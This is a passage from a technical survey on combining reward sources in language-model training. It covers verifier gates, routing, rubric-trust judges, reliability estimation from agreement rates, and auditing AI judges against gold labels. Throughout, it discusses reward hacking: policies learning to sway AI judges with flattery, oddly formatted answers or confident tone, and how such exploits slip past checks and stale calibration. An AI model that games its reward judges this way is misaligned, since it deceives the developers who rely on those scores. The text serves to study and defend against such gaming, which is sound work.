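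About 52% of the answers were correct. A gate treats an answer as wrong if the reward model accepts it but the best checker rejects it. These figures imply that about 40% of such answers are correct, if the two err independently.

Tao and colleagues found that simply blending verifier and reward model scores made training unstable. Their method, HERO, divides the answers to a prompt into those that pass the verifier and those that fail, then rescales the reward model's scores within each group, to between −α and α for failures and between 1 − β and 1 + β for passes. With α and β at 0.1, the best failure gets 0.1 and the worst pass gets 0.9, so the reward model can rank answers within a group but can't place a failure above a pass. With a 4-billion-parameter model, HERO scored 66.3 on hard-to-verify tasks, compared with 57.1 for training with the verifier alone and 54.6 with the reward model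 alone.

The gate has no effect when every answer to a prompt fails. The verifier then provides no signal, so the reward model's ranking decides the update. Tao and colleagues see this as a benefit because the policy can learn from problems it can't yet solve. But with GRPO's normalisation, a small α gives no protection in these groups, because scores between −0.1 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as scores between −1 and 1. On the hardest problems, the policy can therefore learn whatever raises the reward model's score.

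Gates can also veto responses with particular faults. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report for a large open model, describes a reward model that compares each response to an open-ended prompt with a fixed reference. Any response with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language gets zero, however well it does in that comparison.

Instead of averaging conflicting scores, a gate gives any response that fails the verifier a zero, however highly another source rated it. The zero doesn't show that the sources disagreed, so a developer has to record the blocked score too. If a growing number of failed responses have high user ratings, the policy may be learning to please users with bad answers, or the verifier may be rejecting good ones.

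### Routing each output to one source

Routing avoids conflict between sources by using only one to score each output. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) uses a rule-based verifier when a response is verifiable and a reward model when it is open-ended. *Step 3.5 Flash* likewise separates tasks with verifiable rewards from the rest. It uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction-following. For science and mathematics, it checks answers with language models because they led to results 2.0% better on average than a standard mathematics checker did.

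Sending each task only to the source that suits it best is cheap, but it rules out cross-checking. When only one source has scored an output, there is no second score to compare it with, so a developer can't use the stored scores to look for disagreement later.

Some routers use a second source when the first is inconclusive. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains agents to search the web, first compares an answer with the reference by fixed rules and gives a match a reward of 1. If the rules are inconclusive, perhaps because the answer uses another name for the same person, an AI judge scores it between 0 and 1. This gives credit to correct answers with unusual wording, but it also lets the policy influence which source scores its answer, because an answer in an odd format may avoid the rules and reach the judge. As a similar safeguard, *AgentOmnia* (2026) sends an output to an AI judge whenever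 a rule-based check fails to run.

A developer could partly restore the cross-check by sending a random sample of outputs to both the judge and the rules. If the judge approves many answers that the rules would reject, or gives unusually high scores to oddly formatted answers, the router is probably sending exploits to the weaker source.

### Judging whether to trust a rubric

In the system Kawabata and Sugawara describe in *C2* (2026), one source determines whether another is used. A language model writes a rubric for comparing two responses, and an AI judge, which they call a verifier, can follow the rubric or ignore it.

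A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. In one test on 300 pairs of responses, a judge based on Qwen3-8B picked the better response 61.0% of the time without a rubric. Its accuracy rose to 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly and fell to 49.3%, about the same as guessing, with poorly rated ones.

To teach the judge which rubrics to trust, they generated 16 for each pair of responses and measured how each rubric changed the model's preference, *m*. This is the log-probability of choosing the response that the preference data marks as better, minus that of choosing the other. A rubric counts as helpful if it makes *m* positive and higher than it was without a rubric, and as misleading if it makes *m* negative and lower. They kept the most helpful and most misleading rubric for each pair, then trained the rubric writer to produce the helpful kind and the judge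 to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing a response. When the trained judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards it and reruns the judge without a rubric.

On RM-Bench, a test with attractive but wrong responses, the Qwen3-8B version scored 87.8%, compared with 81.3% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara also varied the mix of good and bad rubrics. As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 76% to 70% with C2, and from 73% to 52% for the judge that couldn't reject them. A weaker model, Tulu3-8B, sometimes rejected useful rubrics and did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when 90% of the rubrics were good.

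Unlike a weighted sum, C2 records when the judge rejects a rubric, so a developer could count the rejections and investigate any increase. But the labels used to train the judge depend on raters' preferences. If raters preferred the flattering Great Wall answer, a rubric that penalises the factual error would push the judge away from their choice, and the training data would label that rubric misleading. The rubric writer and the judge also start from the same base model, so they are likely to miss some of the same errors. The robustness test used bad rubrics that a model had written by accident, so it doesn't show what would happen if a policy learned to write responses that make the judge distrust a sound rubric.

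### Treating conflict as evidence of a mistake

In *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021), Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof consider what a system should believe when two sources of reward information disagree. In their example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A system that learns from her words is confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices is confident that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong. She may mention toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but keep giving in.

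The standard way to combine evidence is Bayes' rule. If θ stands for the true reward and θ₁ and θ₂ for the two estimates, then

p(θ | θ₁, θ₂) ∝ p(θ) p(θ₁ | θ) p(θ₂ | θ)

The last two terms are likelihoods, which describe how probable each estimate would be if θ were true. Multiplying them is correct if the sources err independently and the likelihoods describe their errors accurately. If a likelihood is wrong, the model is misspecified. When two confident sources then conflict, every possible θ makes at least one of the estimates very improbable. The product is tiny for every θ, and rescaling it to add up to 1 can turn these meaningless values into a firm conclusion.

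Suppose one source rates a response 8 out of 10 and another rates it 2, and the developer assumes that each has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With no other information, multiplying the two likelihoods gives a normal distribution centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Under the developer's assumptions, a gap of six points or more should occur in about one in 45,000 pairs, so the assumptions are almost certainly wrong. The combined estimate doesn't show this, because two ratings of 5 would have given the same result. Its small standard deviation also implies high confidence in a value that neither source supports.

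Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend retreating to a broader distribution that gives real weight to both estimates and to possibilities between them. This is useful if the system can learn more later. In their test environment, an agent can make flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. If one reward favours cake and the other toast, the agent should make dough, which both need, and then wait for more information. An agent that adds the two rewards would instead go on to make whichever food scored slightly higher.

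Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) simulates an agent that follows one of the two original rewards part of the time and the other the rest of the time, then infers a single reward function that would explain the agent's behaviour. Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution over reward functions. Following any of them yields at least as much true reward, on average, as following the worse of the two original rewards. No method can guarantee more without knowing which source is right.

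Simple addition can also be justified. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi suggests that maximising a weighted sum of several people's utilities leads to an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that this applies when the utilities are correctly specified. The theorem therefore supports a weighted sum for balancing real interests, such as brevity and detail, but not for averaging a sound source with an influenced one.

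The broader distribution offers no protection when both sources reward the same bad behaviour. By design, if both rewards lead to the same behaviour in some respect, so does every reward function in MIRD's distribution. If users and an AI judge both reward flattery, the distribution leaves no possibility that flattery is bad. A variant called MIRD-IF includes more combinations by taking the weight for each feature from either source. It can therefore recover when the sources are wrong about different features, but if both give flattery a positive weight, so does every combination it starts from.

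A system that doubts its sources even when they agree becomes less useful. In one experiment, both rewards favoured baking another cake, with weights of about 0.1 and 1. Of the seven methods compared, only the one using Bayes' rule with normally distributed errors allowed for the possibility that cake was bad, which it would put at about 22% with those weights. It was also the only method that failed to bake the cake, even though baking it was the right choice.

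These experiments used a small grid world whose rules the agent knew. In a realistic environment, drawing even one reward function from MIRD's distribution could take too much computation to be practical. Language-model training also usually needs a single number for each response, so developers can apply the principle more easily than the algorithm. For example, they could withhold the update when the sources' scores differ by more than their known error rates can explain.

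### Conflict in 2026 training recipes

Several recent recipes use fixed weights and rely on a verifier to limit the damage if the policy sways an AI judge. How well this works depends on the verifier's weight. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. An AI judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, for a total of 5 to 25. On some of the data, a program also awards either 0 or 25. The recipe combines the judge's and program's scores at a ratio of 9:1, and the paper calls the program an "objective anchor" that mitigates reward hacking.

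The program's check carries little weight in the combined reward. Failing it lowers the reward by 2.5 points, which the policy can recover by raising the judge's total by 2.8 points, or slightly more than half a grade per criterion. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains a model to make teaching materials, gives its rules more influence. Its reward for slides gives 60% weight to an AI judge's score and 40% to a rule-based score that checks for faults such as overlapping elements, both out of 5. The policy would need to raise the judge's score by two points to offset a three-point loss from the rules.

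*GLM-5* (2026), the report on another large open model, describes a blend of three signals. Rules are precise but cover only what developers can express as rules. Reward models that output a single score are consistent but easier to exploit. Language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit but less consistent. According to the report, the blend should mitigate the weaknesses of each. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, which partly cancel out. But if the policy has found an exploit in one signal, a blend with fixed weights still rewards that exploit in proportion to the signal's weight.

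*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* is more open about this limitation. Its reward combines a rubric score *s_r*, a judge's overall score *s_g*, and the share *s_c* of programmed checks that a response passes:

R = (s_r + s_c + αs_g) / (2 + α)

All three scores run from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight of the overall score. On a benchmark for picking good responses, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall judgement alone 80.0, the two together 84.7, and all three, including the programmed checks, 85.1. In training, adding the programmed checks raised the average result on three tests from 47.8 to 49.9.

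These averages hide conflicts between the signals. With α = 1, a response that fails every programmed check but gets full marks from the rubric and the judge receives 0.67, while one that passes every check but gets 0.5 from the rubric and 0.4 from the judge receives 0.63. The first response scores higher even if the user asked for 100 words and it has 500. The recipe lowers α during training, and once α falls below about 0.83 the second response scores higher, so the same conflict can have opposite outcomes early and late in one run. The paper acknowledges that its fixed rules do "not explicitly resolve severe disagreement among reward sources", and that it did not systematically compare other schedules for α.

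Another approach is to leave the second source out of the reward and use it only as a check. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports training runs for agents that operate a computer. In each run, a reward model supplied the reward, and a rule-based check judged every attempt separately. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate measured by one reward model, CUAJudge, rose 25.0 percentage points more than the rule-based pass rate. The difference was 4.2 points for the paper's own reward model and 2.9 for a third, OS-Themis.

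The policy was not rewarded for satisfying the rules in these runs, so the growing gap stayed visible, whereas a weighted sum would have hidden it. But the gap is a net figure, equal to the share of attempts that only the reward model passes minus the share that only the rules pass. OS-Themis, for example, began 16.9 points below the rules because it was stricter overall. If the policy learned an exploit that only the reward model accepts, and the reward model wrongly rejected an equal number of additional sound attempts, the gap would not change. Developers can avoid this by counting the two kinds of conflict separately.

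## Estimating each source's reliability without gold labels

Weights, gates and corrected rewards all work better when the developer knows how accurate each source is. Measuring accuracy directly requires gold labels. A cheaper method estimates it using only how often the sources agree with one another. This works when the sources' errors are independent given the truth, as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

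### Accuracy from agreement rates

Suppose three sources each pass or fail every output. Half the outputs are good, and each source is as accurate on good outputs as on bad ones. Let p_i be the accuracy of source *i*, and let

a_i = 2p_i − 1

so that a source that guesses has *a* = 0 and a perfect one has *a* = 1. Let m_ij be the share of outputs on which sources *i* and *j* agree, minus the share on which they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so independent errors give

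m_ij = [p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)] − [p_i(1 − p_j) + (1 − p_i)p_j] = a_i a_j

Multiplying m₁₂ by m₁₃ gives a₁²a₂a₃, and dividing by m₂₃ leaves a₁². Therefore

a₁ = √(m₁₂ m₁₃ / m₂₃)

and the same steps give a₂ and a₃.

If the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the pairs of sources agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of outputs, so m₁₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = 0.32 and m₂₃ = 0.24. A developer who saw only these figures would calculate a₁ = √0.64 = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9. The same method gives the other two accuracies exactly.

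The square root could also be negative. If all three sources reversed their verdicts, they would agree exactly as often. This is the mirror-world problem again, so the developer has to assume that most of the sources are better than guessing.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave a general method that also handles unbalanced labels and sources that are better at spotting good cases than bad ones. Its motivating example was clinicians who record different answers about the same patient. The method treats the true answers as latent (unobserved) variables. It starts with a guess at them, such as the majority vote, and estimates each source's error rates as if the guess were correct. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

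Machine-learning researchers later applied the idea to weak supervision, in which many rough labelling rules replace hand-made training labels. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed how to calculate the parameters of a broad class of weak-supervision models directly from triplets of sources, without iteration. Their system, FlyingSquid, estimated the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier methods.

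### What shared errors do to the estimates

Now suppose sources 2 and 3 share some of their errors. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they are both wrong on 15% of outputs, compared with 6% if they erred independently. They now agree on 80% of outputs, so m₂₃ rises to 0.6. Source 1 still errs independently of both, so m₁₂ and m₁₃ stay the same.

| Source | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when 2 and 3 share errors |
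|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best source now looks like the worst. Dependence doesn't have to be extreme to cause this. The errors of sources 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.49, which is between the averages that Kohli (0.39) and Hossain and colleagues (0.56) measured among AI judges.

The mistake carries over into any score built from the estimates. If errors are independent, the best way to combine votes is to weight each source by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. With the faulty estimates, the weights are about 1.1, 3.6 and 1.5, so source 2 outvotes the other two together and the combined verdict is right 80% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 83% of the time, and source 1 by itself 90%.

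The combined score is also badly overconfident. When sources 2 and 3 both contradict source 1, it gives their verdict a 98% chance of being right, although the true chance is 32.5%. Using the correct accuracies in the same formula lowers this to 51%, which still narrowly favors the wrong side. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a more extreme three-judge case, in which a formula that assumes independence gives the wrong label a near-certain probability even with the correct accuracy for every judge.

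This error can lead a developer looking for a swayed source to suspect the wrong one. If a policy learns to write outputs that sway sources 2 and 3 together, those two agree more with each other and less with source 1. Both changes lower source 1's estimated reliability, even though it is the only source that is still sound.

### Weaver

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) reports the largest test of this approach on language models. The system it tests, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and AI judges, called "verifiers" in the paper. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 responses to each question, the 33 sources score every response, and Weaver picks the one most likely to be correct.

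Weaver first turns every score into a pass or a fail. Let π be the share of responses that are correct, and let w_i and v_i be the sensitivity and specificity of source *i*. The probability that sources *i* and *j* both pass a response is then

π w_i w_j + (1 − π)(1 − v_i)(1 − v_j)

and the probability that source *i* passes it is

π w_i + (1 − π)(1 − v_i)

Only the first equation assumes independence. The 33 sources form 528 pairs but have only 66 unknown sensitivities and specificities, so in general no set of values satisfies every equation exactly. Weaver searches for the values that come closest.

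The method then applies Bayes' rule. Each pass from source i multiplies the odds that a response is correct by w_i/(1 − v_i), where w_i is the source's sensitivity and v_i is its specificity. Each fail multiplies the odds by (1 − w_i)/v_i. If a source has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, its pass multiplies the odds by 8. A pass from a copy of that source would multiply them by 8 again, although it adds no information.

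Weaver (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) still relies on labels for 1% of each test, or about five to ten questions, to estimate π and to choose the cut-off between a pass and a fail. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge was 79.0%. Labels for 1% of the data raised it to 84.5% and labels for 5% to 87.5%, after which more labels made no difference. These tests have answer keys, so one known answer is enough to mark all 100 responses to a question. On open-ended tasks, someone would have to judge the responses one by one.

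**Gains over plain averaging.** Weaver's best-known result is an average accuracy of 87.7%, compared with 68.4% for Llama's first response and 69.1% for a plain average of ten leading reward models. But Weaver uses a different set of sources from those ten. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared the two full systems, plain averaging reached 85.3% and Weaver 87.9%. Most of the large gain therefore seems to come from the choice of sources, and a smaller part from the weights. The weights helped most on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where they added 7 points.

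In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) retested Weaver alongside their own method, which uses no labels. They gave Weaver labels for 5% of the questions.

| Test | Random response | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 87.0% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |
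| IMO Shortlist | 53.3% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% |

The first three rows use Weaver's own data. In the last two, which use harder questions and fewer sources, Weaver did no better than plain averaging. On the IMO Shortlist, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the nine sources were about equally accurate and almost independent given the truth, so equal weights were close to ideal. On Humanity's Last Exam, both Weaver and plain averaging did slightly worse than choosing a response at random.

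**Dependence.** Weaver's model has no term for errors that sources share. Its appendices describe two steps that reduce dependence between sources: converting their outputs to pass or fail, and dropping sources with extreme pass rates. If between 20% and 80% of responses are correct, the filter drops any source that passes fewer than 20% or more than 80% of them. In one comparison, dropping sources with extreme pass rates raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. But this kind of filter doesn't check for duplicates, so it would keep two nearly identical judges if both had moderate pass rates.

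Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that the sources' scores have an average correlation of about 0.03, which they take as a sign of diversity. This is weak evidence of independent errors, because accurate sources should agree. Two sources that are right 80% of the time and err independently have an *m* of 0.36, which is also their correlation when half the outputs are good. An average of 0.03 could mean that many of the sources carried little signal, or that positive and negative correlations cancelled out. Lee and colleagues found correlations in the same data when they held the truth fixed. They also tried an older method that assumes full independence, and it did worse than plain averaging in 7 of 10 settings.

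Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, found another limit when they used Weaver to check room and poster designs. Their sources were short programs written by GPT-5.4. The method failed with Weaver's own filter, but worked after they used about ten human-labelled layouts to drop the unreliable programs.

None of the Weaver experiments trained a policy against the combined score. Llama wrote its responses without feedback from the 33 sources, and Weaver only chose among them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues leave training to future work. Zhang and colleagues did let a layout generator revise its designs in response to the combined verdict, and a human evaluator judged the results better. But the generator responded to written comments on single designs, which puts far less pressure on the sources than thousands of training updates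 would.

### Looking for shared errors without labels

With three sources, the developer has three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. The equations usually have a solution whether or not the errors are independent, so nothing in the figures reveals a false assumption. A fourth source brings the number of agreement rates to six, and independence then requires

m₁₂ m₃₄ = m₁₃ m₂₄ = m₁₄ m₂₃

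Suppose we add a fourth source with an accuracy of 0.8 and independent errors to the earlier example. The first two products are both 0.115, but the third is 0.288 because sources 2 and 3 share errors. The developer can tell from the mismatch that a pair of sources shares errors, but not whether it is sources 2 and 3 or sources 1 and 4. A fifth source would identify the pair, provided that only one pair shares errors.

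FUSE uses a more general test. It calculates a covariance for each group of three sources as well as for each pair. If errors are independent, dividing the covariance of sources *i*, *j* and *k* by the covariance of *i* and *j* gives a result that depends only on *k* and on the share of good outputs. If the result changes with the choice of *i* and *j*, the errors within some triplet are not independent. FUSE picks each source's cut-off between pass and fail to make these results vary as little as possible before it estimates accuracies. Lee and colleagues built the method this way because they consider independence across all the sources both unlikely and impossible to test.

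Passing the test doesn't prove independence within triplets either. If good and bad outputs are equally common, and the sources make the same pattern of errors on both, every three-way covariance is zero. The example above would then pass the test, even with the fourth source.

A bias shared by most of the panel is even harder to detect. Suppose three sources respond to whether an output looks convincing. They judge this correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent errors, and 75% of convincing outputs are good while 75% of unconvincing ones are bad. The agreement rates are the same as in the first example, so the estimates are again 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But the sources correctly judge whether an output is good only 70%, 65% and 60% of the time. The estimates are too high because the hidden variable that explains the votes is whether an output looks convincing, not whether it is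 good.

Adding a reliable source doesn't correct this. An answer key that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to how convincing an output looks, would agree less often with the other three. The formula would put its accuracy at 70%, level with the weakest of them, and all the products would match. The 2*q* condition rules out this kind of swayed majority.

### Modelling the dependence

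Some methods try to estimate the dependence along with the accuracies. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose particles influence their neighbours. Let J_j be 1 if judge *j* passes an output and 0 if not. The log-odds that the output is good are

b₀ + Σ b_j J_j + Σ b_jk J_j J_k

where the last sum runs over all pairs of judges. If two judges tend to pass the same bad outputs, their b_jk can be negative, so that a joint pass counts for less than two separate ones.

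A test of this method used six judges, including two Claude models and DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks. Compared with a weighted vote that assumes independence, accuracy rose from 82% to 90% on whether a passage answers a question, from 72% to 79% on toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% on faulty summaries. Fitting the model required 1,000 to 3,000 judged items per task but no labels.

Estimating reliability without labels also takes enough judges. The votes of three judges can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. A model with independent errors has exactly seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of good outputs. The Ising model has 13, so votes alone can't determine them. Six judges give 63 numbers for 43 unknowns, so the method becomes feasible, but only if the judges' votes depend on each other only in pairs. The proofs also assume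 that the developer knows the correct model, and Balasubramanian and colleagues have not shown that their fitting procedure finds it. They suggest checking the result against a small labelled set.

Other methods replace independence with a different kind of information:

- **A known structure.** Some earlier methods assume that sources fall into nested groups, such as workers at the same firm. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that this rarely suits language models, whose training data and designs overlap in less orderly ways.
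- **The content of the outputs.** Arachie and Huang (2022), in *Data Consistency for Weakly Supervised Learning*, require similar items to get similar labels. In a synthetic test, nine of their ten sources were near-copies of the tenth. FlyingSquid labelled 62.2% of items correctly, slightly less than a majority vote, while their method managed 79.0%. But they had given each item 200 features related to its true label, which amounts to a large amount of extra evidence. If the sources all reward flattery, a method that looks at content could simply learn that flattering answers are good.
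- **Some gold labels.** Hossain and colleagues use labelled examples to measure error correlations, then rank verdicts by how much independent support they have. Each verdict's score is the square root of the effective number of judges who back it. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 score 1.34, compared with 3 if they were independent.

The third approach works when most judges share the same errors. If only a smaller group does, Hossain and colleagues count the supporters outside that group, which requires first identifying its members. They prove that none of the fixed rules they tested is best in both situations, so they trained a selector to choose a rule using labelled examples. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, each with 100 human labels, the selector chose a plain majority vote every time.

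### Limits that need no assumptions

A developer can still draw some conclusions without assuming anything about the judges' errors. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two judges who disagree can't both be perfect. The same reasoning limits how accurate they can be. Suppose one judge passes 90 of 100 outputs and another passes 30. They must disagree on at least 60 outputs, and one of them is wrong each time. At least one judge has therefore made 30 or more errors and is right on no more than 70 outputs.

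*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes an alarm that detects inaccurate judges without an answer key. The developer sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether any possible answer key would let every judge meet it. If none would, at least one judge is below the minimum. The alarm has no false positives, however the judges' errors are correlated, but it doesn't identify the judge responsible. It can also miss many failures. If all the judges give the same verdicts, some answer key would make them all perfect, so the alarm doesn't go off even if the whole panel has been swayed.

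## Auditing cheap sources against gold labels

To audit a cheap source, the developer collects gold labels for a sample of outputs the source has scored, then compares the labels with the scores. The audit can expose an exploit that every cheap source rewards, as long as the gold standard doesn't reward it too. The developer may have to judge many thousands of outputs from a few hundred labels.

### Choosing the gold standard

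A gold standard should measure what the developer wants and share few mistakes with the cheap source. For a factual answer, the label could come from an expert with reference books and no time limit. For a program, it could come from a much larger test suite and a careful code review. Raters with only a few minutes per answer are a poor choice, because a model can learn to mislead them. The labels must also stay out of the training reward, or the model can learn to sway whoever produces them.

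AI models can replace expert labellers at lower cost, but this makes shared mistakes more likely. Plesner and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as "golden" judges, though they acknowledged that none is a perfect reference. The three models agreed on 81.5% of 454 rubric criteria for medical answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini contradicted each other on 15.6% of the criteria, so at least one of them was wrong on 7.8% or more of the criteria.

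Two human experts also reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since a judge that is wrong 5.8% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors in 50 verdicts.

### Sampling and labelling

The audit sample should come from the policy's current responses. Plesner and colleagues measured how well cheap judges agreed with golden judges on a fixed set of responses, then used the cheap judges to train policies. On legal and financial tasks, the average response grew during training from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of responses were cut off at the limit, depending on the run. A judge's accuracy on the original responses may be a poor guide to its accuracy on these later ones.

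Each output also needs a known chance of selection, or the developer can't generalise from the sample to the rest. A simple random sample meets this condition, but it will contain few outputs for small groups of users. A developer who worries about harm aimed at one group should therefore sample that group separately.

Labellers should see the prompt and the output but not the cheap source's score. Someone who knows that a judge gave an answer full marks may look less hard for mistakes, which would make the judge seem more accurate than it is. For the same reason, labellers shouldn't know whether a disagreement prompted the audit or which stage of training the output comes from. Mixing in some outputs from earlier audits also helps check the labellers. If they pass more of the old outputs than before, their standards have changed.

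The number of labels depends on how rare the problem is. If it affects a share *f* of outputs, the chance that *n* random audits include no case is (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the developer needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

which is roughly 3/f. A problem that affects 2% of outputs takes 149 audits, and one that affects 0.2% takes about 1,500.

These figures assume that the gold labellers catch every case. If they catch only half, the second figure doubles to about 3,000, and if they miss every case the cheap source misses, no number of audits is enough. Labellers can also raise false alarms. If a problem affects 0.2% of outputs, 1,500 audits will include about three real cases, but labellers who wrongly flag 1% of sound outputs will also report about fifteen false ones.

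### Flagged and agreed outputs

Auditing only the outputs on which two sources disagree finds more problems per label, but it can't show how common the problem is. In the earlier example with correlated errors, 200 outputs sway source A. Of these, 80 are among the 1,550 outputs on which source B disagrees with A, and 120 are among the 8,450 on which it agrees. A developer who labelled only the disagreements would miss those 120.

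The remedy is to label a random sample from each group and weight the results by the size of the groups:

overall rate = (share flagged × rate among flagged) + (share agreed × rate among agreed)

Suppose the developer labels 300 outputs from each group. They should find about 15 swayed outputs among the flagged ones (5.2%) and 4 among the agreed ones (1.4%). Pooling all 600 labels without weights would give 3.3%. Weighting each group by its share of all outputs gives the correct rate, 0.155 × 5.2% + 0.845 × 1.4% = 2.0%. The weights are needed because each label from the flagged group represents about 5 outputs, while each label from the agreed group represents about 28.

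A small sample of the outputs the sources agree on isn't enough. If the developer checked only 60, it would have a 42% chance of finding no swayed outputs and might conclude that outputs are safe whenever the sources agree.

To collect examples of an exploit, the developer should concentrate the gold labels on flagged outputs. To estimate the overall rate, they should divide the labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. In this example, 153 of the 600 labels should go to flagged outputs and 447 to agreed ones. The estimate would then have a standard error of 0.55 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.57 from a simple random sample of the same size. If B caught 90% of the swayed outputs, as in the original version of the example, the standard error would fall to 0.38. Checking for disagreement therefore reduces the number of gold labels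 needed only to the extent that the second source makes different mistakes.

### Correcting the pass rate

Audits also allow the developer to correct a cheap source's average score. Suppose an AI judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, so it passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If the share of good answers is θ, the judge's pass rate follows the same equation as in Weaver:

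p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is J from the first section, the gap between the pass rates of good and bad outputs. If this judge passes 80% of answers, the corrected figure is 0.50/0.65, or 77%.

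Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for AI judges and show which way the raw pass rate errs. It is too high when true quality is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low above that level. For this judge, the crossover is at 86%, so the pass rate flatters any policy with lower quality.

They also show that the correction stays valid when the share of good answers differs between the outputs under test and the audited ones. If that share dropped from 77% to 60% and the judge stayed the same, the pass rate would fall to 69%, and the formula would correctly give 60%. This requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether the answer is good. A policy that learns to sway the judge breaks this condition, because the verdict then also depends on the features of the answer that sway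 the judge.

### Out-of-date calibration

Suppose training teaches the policy to write bad answers that the judge likes. The judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.40, true quality falls to 60%, and sensitivity doesn't change. The pass rate is now 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60, or 81%. A developer who still uses the old specificity calculates

(0.81 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 78%

| | Before training | After training |
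|---|---|---|
| Judge's specificity | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 81% |
| Quality by the old correction | 77% | 78% |
| True quality | 77% | 60% |

The corrected score rises slightly while true quality drops by 17 points. The formula would give exactly 60% with the new specificity, but the developer can learn that specificity only from fresh gold labels.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error for a developer who audits a judge on one model's answers and applies the result to another model's. The policy before and after training can be treated as two such models. If Δ means the new value minus the old one and θ is the new policy's true quality, then with plenty of labels the error is

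[θ × Δsensitivity − (1 − θ) × Δspecificity] / old J

In the example, this is 0.40 × 0.30/0.65, or 18 points. Dividing by J makes the error larger when the judge was already weak.

The formula also shows that checking J alone can miss a change in the judge's errors. Suppose a policy learns a confident tone that makes the judge more lenient towards everything. Sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.65. J stays at 0.60, but the old correction now overstates quality by 0.05/0.60, or 8.3 percentage points, whatever the true quality is. A developer should therefore check sensitivity and specificity separately for changes.

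Fiedler tested reused calibration on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote out their reasoning, and a judge read it without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The gold labels came from the answer key. In one arrangement, Qwen represented an established model with labels and Gemma a challenger without them, much like a developer's old audited policy and a newly trained one. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and used them to correct both models' scores.

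On biology questions, Gemma was the better model by 4.8 percentage points. The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge. The differences are separate estimates, so they don't always match the other columns exactly.

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
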